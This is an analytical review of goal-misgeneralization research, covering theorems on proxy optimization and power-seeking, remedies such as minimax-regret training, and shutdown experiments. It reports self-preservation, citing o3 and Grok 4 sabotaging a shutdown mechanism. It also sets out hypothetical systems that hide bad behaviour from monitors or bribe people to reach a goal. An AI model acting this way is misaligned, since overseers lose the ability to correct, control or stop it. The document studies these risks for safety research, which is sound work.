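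Hadshar found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization as of 2023, and all the examples she found came from demonstrations. We would expect this if testing filters out bad systems, but also if the systems of the time were too limited to do much damage, so the record up to then does not show how well testing does this filtering.

Evan Hubinger had doubts about the red-seeking lunar lander because he thought dangerously robust skill needs optimization, and those doubts apply to this premise too. He thought an objective that switches between fixed cases would be fairly easy to interpret. He was more concerned about systems whose own optimization changes their objective, as seems to happen in people. Another participant in that discussion supported him, arguing that a large enough table of responses could in principle replace search, but that if bundles of heuristics worked as well as search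 in complex environments, it would be hard to explain why humans evolved to search over possible actions.

The network inside AlphaGo that picks strong moves without looking ahead is evidence against the most general form of this claim, but Go is a closed game with fixed rules. Hubinger may be right about systems that have to cope with the open world. If so, premise 2 holds for dangerous levels of skill only in systems that search. Finding search in a system still would not settle whether a particular failure was one of goal or of capability. Wei Dai's version of the blue-shooting robot, for example, plans its shots and still wastes them on a hologram. Researchers who disagree about the diagnosis could still accept Hubinger's claim and use it to decide what to look for inside a dangerous system.

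### How bad a skilled failure can be

The sphere-visiting agent did worse by skilfully following a misleading partner than it would have done by standing still. To argue that such losses can be unlimited, Langosco and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. It concerns a person who cannot change the world directly and has to work through a robot. The assumptions are:

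- A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the person cares about. The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so nobody can keep increasing everything at once.
- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it cannot fall.
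- The robot receives a proxy utility that rises with each of J attributes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L.
- The robot changes the state gradually, always staying within the feasible states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

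How much this hurts the person depends on the floors. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, the person's utility is x + y, and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The starting state, x = y = 0, is the best possible. The proxy includes only x.

| Unmentioned attribute y | Highest feasible x | Person's utility x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −10 | 0.69312 | −9.31 |
| −100 | 0.69315 | −99.31 |

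Lowering y from −10 to −100 raises x by about 0.00002 and reduces the person's utility by 90 units. A robot that maximizes only the proxy will lower y anyway. If y could not fall below −1, the person would lose only about half a unit.

The second theorem generalises this. Call optimization u-costly if it eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower. Then the following two statements are equivalent:

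- For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges.
- For every level u, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ is below B.

Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. It rules out worlds in which an enormous amount of one good can make up for the ruin of another.

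Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

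Under these assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box and reason only about the sequence of states it produces, so a market or a government department could take its place. In their model the designers write an incomplete objective, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct and the agent's behaviour diverged from it. The proof still applies to CoinRun because it requires only that something pushes an incomplete measure to its limit.

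That requirement is hard to justify without attributing a goal. If a system wants more of something, we naturally expect it to keep getting more. An observer who has only seen the system behave in a directed way across a range of situations has no such reason to expect the behavior to continue without limit. Once the CoinRun agent reaches the right-hand wall, it cannot get further right by sacrificing anything else. Failures that vary from run to run, as they often did on long tasks in the Hot Mess study, would not push any single measure to its limit either.

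The model also complicates the contrast between skill and incompetence. Its worst robot is wasteful, raising an attribute in the proxy slightly while destroying a huge amount of one the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best guarantee against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing and the proxy contains the attributes that matter most to the person at that moment, the person is sure to gain while the state stays close to where it began. The person can keep gaining by updating the proxy at regular intervals, provided the robot does not change the world too quickly. So the danger in the model comes from sustained optimization of a fixed, incomplete proxy, and the remedy requires a robot that does not hinder people when they change the proxy or switch the robot off.

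### Training that could have been aimed elsewhere

The usual reason for expecting a system to hinder people is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal. This idea can be stated without referring to a particular system's goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) count a trained system as seeking power when its actions lead to states from which an agent could do well, on average, under a wide range of reward functions. Power in this sense is a property of situations, because it consists of the options they leave open.

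Turner and Tadepalli introduce their result with the game Pac-Man. In a simplified version, Pac-Man either dies at once by running into a ghost, or survives and eats a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Two of the assignments make death the best outcome, and four make it one of the fruits. Survival is best under most assignments simply because more of the outcomes require it.

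They generalise this to any procedure with an adjustable setting θ, such as a training method whose setting is the reward function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every θ that makes A more likely than B, there are n rearrangements of θ that make B more likely than A, and these rearranged settings are all different. The theorem is that among all rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man case, n is 2.

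The procedure doesn't have to choose well. In one of the paper's examples, it reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1, so Pac-Man survives under five of the six settings. In another, it picks one of the three outcomes at random, whatever its setting, and Pac-Man survives two times in three. A procedure that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost is not retargetable.

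The random procedure has no goal, so the theorem does not require the system to have one. It requires only a selection process that someone could have aimed at a different target. Turner and Tadepalli state explicitly that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained system.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" predicts that better training methods will be more retargetable. Its main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the reward for collecting items, so changing that reward can't redirect it to another room. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room because a key there is worth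 more than the sword, swapping the two values will produce an agent that leaves.

However, the result depends on what the process can be aimed at. In one variation, the player dies unless it first climbs down a ladder, one of five possible actions. If the setting assigns values directly to actions, most settings favour one of the four fatal ones. If it assigns values to later outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because only a living player can reach the other rooms. The theorem therefore predicts survival only for training that can be aimed at distant outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this, and they think training that can be redirected only between actions is less worrying but also less useful.

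A second limitation, more important for the argument, is that the theorem counts settings, and its conclusions are, in the words of *The Veto Variable* (2026), "not facts about any fixed agent". Developers do not choose a reward at random from all the rearrangements of some other reward. To apply the theorem to advanced systems, Turner and Tadepalli bring goals back into the argument by speculating that such systems may optimize goals represented inside them, and that different rewards would instil different goals.

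### From the training process to one trained system

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bridge this gap. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They then put the agent in a situation it never encountered in training, where one action shuts it down permanently.

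Suppose the agent's reward function makes shutting down the best choice. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but can return to some other states repeatedly, so if it gives enough weight to the future, the shutdown reward must be larger than the reward for any state it could keep revisiting. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states makes it better to stay active. The swap affects only states that never came up in training, so the new reward function fits the training record as well as the old one. If there are n states to swap with, then for every compatible reward function that makes shutdown the better choice, at least n make staying active better. With nine such states, staying active is better under at least 90 percent of them.

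Krakovna and Kramar argue that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown. Their simplifying assumptions include that the agent learns a goal and that training draws it at random from the goals compatible with that training. The random draw is doubtful because, as Shah and colleagues note, inductive biases usually make some generalizations much more likely than others. The proof also requires that shutdown never occurs in training and that the agent can't return to any situation it trained on. It therefore doesn't apply to a system trained to accept shutdown, at least for the kinds of shutdown included in the training.

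If the argument dropped the goal and assumed that training draws behaviour at random, the system would still tend to avoid shutdown on its first move, because most moves lead elsewhere. But if one action in five shuts it down and the option stays open, its chance of avoiding shutdown 20 times in a row is only about 1 percent. A system that optimizes a reward for staying active would avoid it every time. The system is hard to stop because it acts optimally for some reward over many steps, which is what the assumption about goals provides.

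An observer can also reach the fourth premise from the system's behaviour. A system directed at an outcome changes course when something blocks its usual route, and a person trying to stop it is one kind of obstacle. If it also changes course when people intervene, it resists correction, whatever is going on inside it. Unlike the theorems, this argument gives no reason to expect resistance before anyone has seen it. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that writes code so that people will click a "merge" button to accept it. Once capable enough, the system hacks into banks and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible and offer it only to show how a catastrophe could happen. In training, the system writes useful code that people accept, and this behaviour is directed at getting clicks. But the prediction that it would turn to bribery once it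 could comes from attributing to it a goal of getting clicks.

Thorstad doubts such predictions even for systems that do have goals. He distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that more money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The catastrophe argument depends on the third claim, and he thinks neither examples of misgeneralization nor the theorems establish it.

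To show that language models understand which means are off limits, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence about what a system would do. Hadshar gives little weight to experiments in which language models express a willingness to seek power, because the models may only be reproducing similar text from their training. The same caution applies to refusals.

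### Three prisoners

The comparison of Alice, Bob and Carol in the comments on Barnett's 2019 post is relevant to Thorstad's point about competing aims. Bob has many other interests and works on his escape for an hour a day. He divides that hour between noticing how the guards behave and thinking about how to get out.

The commenter imagined a prison with five layers of security, each of which works 90 percent of the time. Carol, who would leave only if she found an open door, has a one in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of getting past all five, because the layers fail independently. Bob looks for a moment when all five will fail together, or causes one. Alice, who thinks about nothing but escaping, will find a good plan sooner than Bob, but the commenter thought they differed only in degree.

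The prison's calculation is wrong as soon as Bob's behaviour makes the failures coincide, whether he truly wants to escape or has an odd habit of studying guards. Likewise, multiplying the failure rates of safeguards around an AI system is valid only if nothing in the system's behaviour links the failures, and a small share of directed behaviour can link them. Bob's directed behaviour takes up so little of his day that a measure of directedness averaged over the whole day would put him close to Carol.

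The example shows that pursuing many other aims does not make a system safe. It doesn't show that trained systems have an hour like Bob's. Thorstad could reply that most people who value other things never plan a robbery, and the example of the prisoners does not address that objection.

### Behaviour that changes under observation

For the last premise, Shah and colleagues compare two very knowledgeable AI systems. A1 does its task as the designers intended. A2 pursues something else but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so a developer cannot tell from the training record which one they have. Shah and colleagues say that A2 will be plotting to get around human oversight.

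The premise can be stated without referring to A2's knowledge or plot. A system conceals its behaviour, in a neutral sense, if it behaves acceptably where overseers would notice a problem and produces the unwanted outcome mainly where they would not. A simple rule can do this. For example, an engine controller with no beliefs about inspectors could run the engine cleanly whenever the wheels turn but the steering wheel stays still, as on a test bench, and dirtily on the road.

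Premise 1 explains how such a system could come out of training. Developers can correct only the behaviour they see. If the system's inputs reveal whether anyone is checking, training doesn't determine how it behaves when no one is. Such a system would also pass the tests that Hadshar expects to keep bad systems out of use. But this shows only that concealment is possible. Shah and colleagues take it seriously because a system that knows its actions are unwelcome has a motive to hide them. They add that without this knowledge it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

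Attributing knowledge and a goal to a system also changes how people should expect it to respond to a new kind of monitoring. The engine controller responds to one cue, so an inspector who measures exhaust on an open road will catch it. A2 would adjust to any monitoring it understood, including kinds that did not exist during its training. An observer could describe this neutrally by recording that the system's behaviour changes with the chance of detection across many kinds of monitoring. But that record covers only the kinds already tried, and anyone who expects concealment under new kinds is relying on a view about what the system knows and wants.

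| Premise | In neutral wording | What the neutral version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training leaves behaviour in new situations undetermined | Holds | An estimate of how often behaviour goes wrong |
| 2. Some of the behaviours left open are skilled | Holds; testing removes the visible failures, and Hubinger's doubt would limit dangerous skill to systems that search | Evidence about which unwanted behaviours get past testing |
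| 3. Skilled behaviour toward an unwanted outcome can be far worse than incompetence | Weakens: single cases show it, but unlimited loss requires a system that pushes an incomplete measure to its limit | A reason to expect the system to keep pushing |
| 4. Such systems gain power or resist correction | Holds as a tendency across the settings of a retargetable training process; needs a goal attribution to predict what one trained system will do | Observations of the system when people intervene |
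| 5. Such systems behave differently when nobody is watching | Can be stated neutrally and is possible; needs a goal attribution to predict concealment from new kinds of monitoring | A way to test behaviour under monitoring that does not yet exist |

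## What is lost in prediction and in choosing a remedy

A neutral description covers what a system does and leaves the cause open. People who find a failure usually also want to predict what the system will do next and repair it, and the cause can matter for both.

### Three agents that run past the coin

In a hypothetical version of CoinRun, each level ends at a door. In training, the door and the coin are together at the far right, and touching the coin earns the reward. Training produces three different agents. When the coin is in the middle of a level, all three clear the monsters and pits, run past the coin and finish at the door.

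Three agents can fit all four clauses even though they would respond differently to further changes. The first looks for the door and reaches it. The second would go to a coin if it could recognise one, but it can't tell the coin from the scenery, so it heads for the far right, where coins have always been. The third habitually moves right and jumps over obstacles. Each is skilled at reaching the far right, directed at it, and persistent wherever the coin lies, and in each case the designers wanted something else.

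| Agent | The door moves to the left of the start | The agent learns to recognise coins | The agent's planning improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the door | Goes left to the door | Still runs past the coin | Reaches the door in harder levels |
| Cannot recognise the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Reaches the far right more reliably and still misses the coin |
| Has a habit of moving right | Runs right | Still runs past the coin | Does not change, because it does not plan |

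The middle column assumes that the agent is taught to recognise coins without being rewarded for touching them. Ordinary training with scattered coins would teach it to recognise coins and reward it for touching them at the same time.

Someone who knows the cause can fill in a row before running any of the tests. A neutral observer can only predict that the agent will keep reaching the far right in levels like those it has already played. That prediction is correct for all three agents, but it doesn't cover what they will do in a level where the door has moved.

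Published accounts of the real CoinRun agent differ in this way. In the standard account, it heads for the end of the level. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, it went to the coin's original location. After watching it run through a permeable wall, Langosco and colleagues preferred the description "move right".

Results in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This is evidence against the idea that the agent sees the coin and gives it no weight, but it fits more than one row of the table. An agent that seeks the door, or one that runs right by habit, could also fail to represent the coin.

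The same finding complicates a test of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), in which an observer moves the coin and checks whether the agent adapts. An agent trained with coins in many places adapts, which is evidence that it intends to get the coin, but the standard agent does not adapt. However, the test assumes that the observer and the agent share a causal model of the environment. If the agent has no representation of coins, that assumption fails, and its indifference to the coin's position is little evidence of what it would pursue if it could see one.

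### Goals that predict too much

Attributing a goal yields more predictions than a neutral description does, and some of them can be wrong. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Picking the red line suggests a preference for shape over colour, but the agents' choices in this test were clearly correlated with their choices between a green line and a red line, which have the same shape. The paper concludes that the apparent preference for shape comes from something arbitrary, the colour channel an agent uses to detect its target.

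Screens make yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent that relies on the green channel would see the yellow gem and miss the red line, while one that relies on the red channel would see both. Someone who thought the second agent had a preference for lines would expect it to pursue a blue line too, but its reliance on the red channel gives no reason to expect that.

A trained agent can also fit more than one description. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) analyses a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. "It seeks the corner" and "it seeks the cheese" each predict only part of this behaviour. To predict it better, an observer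 needs to know which features of a maze make the agent more likely to go to one or the other.

### Predicting choices from training history

The maze agents of Brown and Young show that prediction does not always depend on settling the diagnosis. Besides fitting a score to each object, they built a model that takes only an agent's training history and predicts its choices among objects it has never met. They give each object a value,

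value = φ · S w.

Here φ lists the object's features, such as "red" and "cross". The ten numbers in w start out the same for every agent and change during simulated training. The matrix S stays fixed and determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The odds that an agent chooses one object over another are e raised to the difference in their values.

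For an agent trained to completion on one target, starting with w at zero, the value of any other object φ′ works out as

value(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · S Sᵀ φ) / ‖Sᵀ φ‖²,

where φ is now the target and τ allows for agents that pursue their targets imperfectly. Suppose S counts shape with a weight of 2 and colour with a weight of 1, with no spillover between features, and 1/τ is 5. After training on a red cross, a black cross has a value of 5 × 4/5 = 4, and a red ring has a value of 5 × 1/5 = 1. The agent should then choose the black cross about 20 times as often as the red ring, since e³ is about 20.

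Brown and Young fitted 57 such fixed numbers to 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. When fitted only to agents with one training target, the model also predicted the choices of agents trained on two targets in succession. It did better than a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order well. The evidence comes from one type of network and one training algorithm in small mazes, with a single training run for each training history.

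A high weight for shape in S could mean that the network detects shapes easily or that training readily attaches value to them. The model predicts well without distinguishing these possibilities. So a bare description lacks, among other things, a tested account of how training affects behaviour, and researchers can supply one without deciding whether a goal or a capability failed. But the model would not help with the last column of the table about the three agents, because nothing in it corresponds to planning.

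### When better planning makes things worse

Ngo and colleagues argue that developers need the diagnosis to avoid choosing a harmful repair. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward in each state. The agent uses the transition model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores the results with the reward model and acts on the best sequence.

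A better transition model will probably help an agent that fails because it mispredicts the results of its actions. But it can make matters worse if the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong result. A broad upgrade that usually improves generalization may therefore be useless or harmful. For example, if the sphere-visiting agent with a misleading partner were better at navigating, it would follow the partner to more wrong spheres and collect more penalties.

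*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites this warning as a reason to look for remedies aimed at this failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that AI systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively as they become more capable.

Much of this argument can be made in neutral terms. If a system skilfully brings about an unwanted outcome, increasing that skill will probably produce more of it, whatever the cause. Better planning would not make any of the three agents that run past the coin collect it more often. A developer could adopt a rule against adding general skill to a system that shows the dangerous pattern, and could follow it without diagnosing the cause.

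The cautious rule fails for at least one kind of system. A planner's reward model may correctly give the coin the highest score while its transition model wrongly predicts that running to the far right always produces a coin. This planner also runs skilfully past coins to the far right and fits all four clauses. A better transition model is the right repair, but a developer following the cautious rule would withhold it. To know that this is the right repair, the developer has to look for the error in the transition model.

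Some systems allow such a check. PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an example, has separate models for predicting states and rewards. Many others consist of a single network with no labelled parts, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question whether such networks plan implicitly. A developer of such a system might accept the argument and still be unable to tell which of the two faults an upgrade would address.

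### Monster Gridworld

Another kind of remedy changes the training situations but not the agent's design. Shah and colleagues tested it in Monster Gridworld, on the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples, and the agent can carry up to ten shields. Monsters chase the agent and have a 20 percent chance of moving twice each turn, so the agent cannot simply outrun them.

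The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They dropped the best and worst run for each length and tested the remaining eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps.

| Length of training episodes | What the agent met in training | Behaviour in 200-step tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | Monsters almost always present | Collects more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps |
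| 100 steps | Also periods without monsters | Almost identical to the agent trained on 200 steps |
| 200 steps | The same length as the test | Collects shields at about the rate of a random agent once the monsters are gone |

Even the agent trained on short episodes had some evidence of what its designers wanted, because it earned points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. Shah and colleagues describe its test behaviour as in the middle of a range, from preferring shields only while monsters are around, as intended, to always preferring them.

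This agent may have come to value shields for their own sake, or it may never have learned to check whether any monsters were left, since it rarely had reason to. Longer episodes correct the behaviour in either case, because they give the agent practice in a grid with no monsters left and also make it lose reward by hoarding shields. The researchers did not have to choose between the explanations, and their success does not show which was true.

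The same reasoning applies to the three imaginary agents. If coins appear all over the level and collecting them earns reward, the agent that seeks the door is no longer rewarded for it, the agent that cannot see coins gets both practice and a reason to learn, and the agent that runs right out of habit loses points. This fits Shah and colleagues' results on CoinRun itself, where agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level could collect coins placed anywhere in it.

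Teaching coin recognition alone would repair only one of the three agents. More varied training works in more cases because the reward penalises the unwanted outcome and the training method changes whatever produced it.

Developers still have to supply the relevant variation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that mitigations generally depend on finding new inputs on which the agent behaves badly. Finding a monster-free grid is easy, but Shah and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, since they often fail to do so even for image classifiers. With a neutral description, developers can look for any situation where skilled behaviour produces an unwanted outcome, but a theory of what the system pursues would narrow the search.

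### An opinionated view of agents

Vladimir Mikulik made that point more generally in 2019, in a discussion of whether to speak of mesa-optimizers or only of malign generalization. He found speaking only of malign generalization too limiting for anyone who wanted a solution. He suspected that solutions would come from "taking an opinionated view on the structure of agents". He thought anyone who held such a view should state its assumptions, explain why it applies to real systems and show how the extra structure could help with alignment. He was not sure that inner search was the right structure, but he expected the right view to involve goal-directedness.

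Another participant gave an example of how structure could help. If the most worrying systems all search internally to some extent, developers might be able to divide them into pieces, either by designing them that way or by using tools for inspecting networks. That would be a much more specific plan than looking for bad inputs.

Matthew Barnett replied that people often describe a phenomenon empirically when they do not yet understand it, with good reason, since relying too heavily on an incorrect model leads to incorrect conclusions about why things happen. His example was a technique for finding the objective that a network maximises, which is very difficult to use if the network isn't an optimizer and so has no explicit objective. His key-collecting network may only follow a simple rule, in which case it has no stored preference for keys to find or edit.

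Another comment in the same discussion, apparently by Rohin Shah, applies the warning to Bob, the prisoner who spends one hour a day on his escape. A system like Bob is still dangerous, but a method that finds an explicit objective and verifies that it is harmless might not work on such a system.

Mikulik accepted Barnett's principle but thought they drew the line between incorrect and acceptable theory in different places. He put optimization on one side and goal-directedness on the other. He also wanted researchers to think about the problem in terms of what they could observe.

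Barnett's reply is a strong argument against acting on an untested theory, but a weaker one against having theories at all. Mikulik had asked for a view with an explanation of why it applies to real agents, and such a view would not mislead in the way Barnett feared. In 2019 neither of them could point to one. Brown and Young's model comes closer, because they tested its predictions on kinds of training they had not used to fit it. It is also specific about how training attaches value to features, but it does not require the agent to search or to contain an objective.

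### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work makes it possible to check whether remedies need a diagnosis. The clearest case is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Its method relies on expected regret, which is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn in a level θ and the reward that the agent's policy π earns there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

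A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Regret measures how far the agent falls short, whatever the cause. Researchers had already promoted this family of methods as a way to learn more efficiently and make skills more robust, so a tool for capability failures also turned out to help with failures that people attribute to goals.

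Ordinary training averages over levels, which lets a rare failure go uncorrected. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1, and only 1 percent of training levels separate the cheese from the corner where it usually lies. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce such a mouse. The adversary would fill training with the levels that separate the two, and the mouse's loss on those levels is large. The paper proves that a policy within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, as long as the adversary could choose from the levels that occur there.

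The experiments only partly support this. They use three mazes, one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys that open chests.

- Ordinary training needed about 10 percent revealing levels to succeed in the corner maze and the key maze, and about 1 percent in the dish maze.
- In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent.
- The strongest method, which edits levels and knows the best possible score exactly, was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to 0.001 percent.
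- With no revealing levels at all, that method could still succeed if its edits were able to create some.
- In the key maze, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results.

The researchers assumed that once the levels that reveal the unintended goal are identified, developers can train the agent in them, and that the reward is reliable there. They did not assume that anyone knows the goal or those levels beforehand. So the remedy requires reliable judgement of outcomes, even in unusual situations, but it does not require an explanation of why the agent gets them wrong. The researchers acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those situations.

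Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a remedy based on a theory of the agent's structure, for agents that plan by imagining target states and then trying to reach them. Because some imagined targets are impossible, Zhao added an evaluator that estimates whether a target is reachable, so that the agent can reject unreachable ones. In a grid game, about 3 percent of one agent's imagined targets were permanently impossible, and about 5 percent were no longer reachable from where it was. With the evaluator, the agent pursued fewer of these targets and did better on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison covered 20 training runs of each version and tests on 80 new tasks.

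Zhao writes that he did not base this work on the division between goal and capability failures, and argues that the evaluator reduces both. Judging whether a target is reachable draws on knowledge of what the agent can do, while rejecting bad targets means pursuing them less. The experiments measure impossible targets and task success, so they do not show how much each kind of failure fell. The "goals" here are also temporary stages in a plan, whereas the dispute about CoinRun concerns what the agent was pursuing throughout. The result still supports Mikulik in one respect, because the repair depended on knowing how the agent plans, which is different from deciding whether its goal or its capability had failed.

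Developers can sometimes find the problem by reading the policy. The agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* has a decision tree as its policy, a set of branching rules that a person can follow. Before any test, the rules showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal wherever it was. Tests confirmed this, as the agent got stuck when the goal and the lava were moved. The doubtful label of goal misgeneralization did no harm here, because the tree showed which features the behaviour depended on.

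In one case, what an agent perceives did affect the choice of remedy. Trinh and colleagues let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and found that this consistently improved performance. But methods that decide when to ask by examining the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. An agent that does not represent the coin has no internal sign that a coin is in an unusual place. Trinh and colleagues conclude that developers need to match the method of asking for help to the agent's training algorithm. Someone who took "wrong goal" to mean that the agent sees the coin and passes it by might have relied on an internal warning that would come too late.

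### Keeping rival hypotheses open

These results support describing the hazard neutrally while treating goal and capability explanations as competing hypotheses, and asking what each implies for the next test or repair. Researchers can use any remedy that works under all the hypotheses. They need to decide between hypotheses only when these imply conflicting remedies, as they do about whether to improve an agent's planning.

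Armstrong and colleagues describe a small version of this for their CoinRun agent. The agent could show a human an image of success under each of two candidate rewards, "get the coin" and "go to the right", and let the human choose. Because both candidates are goals, the choice would not reveal that an agent was unable to find coins, and further practice on the test levels could have fixed that inability without anyone noticing.

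Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent represent all the functions that fit its training data and defer to people whenever the functions' outputs differ. This needs no diagnosis, but they warn that an agent that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious to be useful, and that averaging the functions makes the result depend on how plausible each one seemed at the start. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar approach to the related problem of reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in the reward its designers wrote. It trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, so designers do not have to identify a single correct reward first.

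One can test a capability hypothesis directly by supplying the missing ability and seeing whether the failure goes away. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) does this for agents that navigate by sight while following instructions in words. Its method replaces the output of one capability at one step with the correct output, and attributes the failure to the earliest error whose correction would have prevented it. If the three agents were each given the coin's true position, one would go to the coin and the other two would still run past it. The method considers only capabilities, so one also needs to consider the rival hypothesis that the goal failed. It also requires a place in the system to insert the correct output, which a single network trained from pixels may not have.

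The compromise has drawbacks. The list of hypotheses may omit the true one, and the maze agent that sometimes seeks the cheese shows that two can be true together. Tests take time, which matters if the system is already in use. The approach also helps least when a system conceals its behaviour, because a remedy then has to work where nobody can observe the result. The techniques that Shah and colleagues recommend for deception involve inspecting the network, or using other models with access to the same information, to reveal what the model "knows" about its own bad behaviour. These techniques make sense only if one takes seriously the hypothesis that the model has such knowledge.

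A diagnosis can go out of date. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examines language-model agents on long computer-security tasks. It treats apparent causes of failure as hypotheses and tests them by changing one suspected obstacle at a time. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on. Its successor, Gemini 3.7, usually got that far but still often failed afterwards. By keeping the intervention they had designed for the older model, the researchers noticed that the explanation no longer held. The benchmark was the same, but where and why the agents failed had changed, so a repair chosen for one model might do little for the next.

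## Language-model agents: recording unwanted behaviour before explaining it

Agents built on language models take instructions in ordinary words, and many of them write out reasoning before they act. An observer therefore has more evidence about an unwanted action than a recording of CoinRun provides. Unclear instructions are also a possible cause of the action, besides a failure of the goal or the capability.

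### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

In an experiment published in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when its instructions said that a shutdown might come and that it must comply. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

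Palisade also tried stricter wording, including a prompt instructing models to put allowing the shutdown above all other instructions. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this mostly lowered the rates, but not to zero, and the rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93 to 97 percent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, looks for a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the notice came with the third problem. The task required the model to submit answers to every problem, so it could not both obey and finish. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem.

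| What the instructions said | When the shutdown came | Compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems | During the task | 7% |
| Also: a shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Also: allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | During the task | 100% |
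| Solve the problems | After the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

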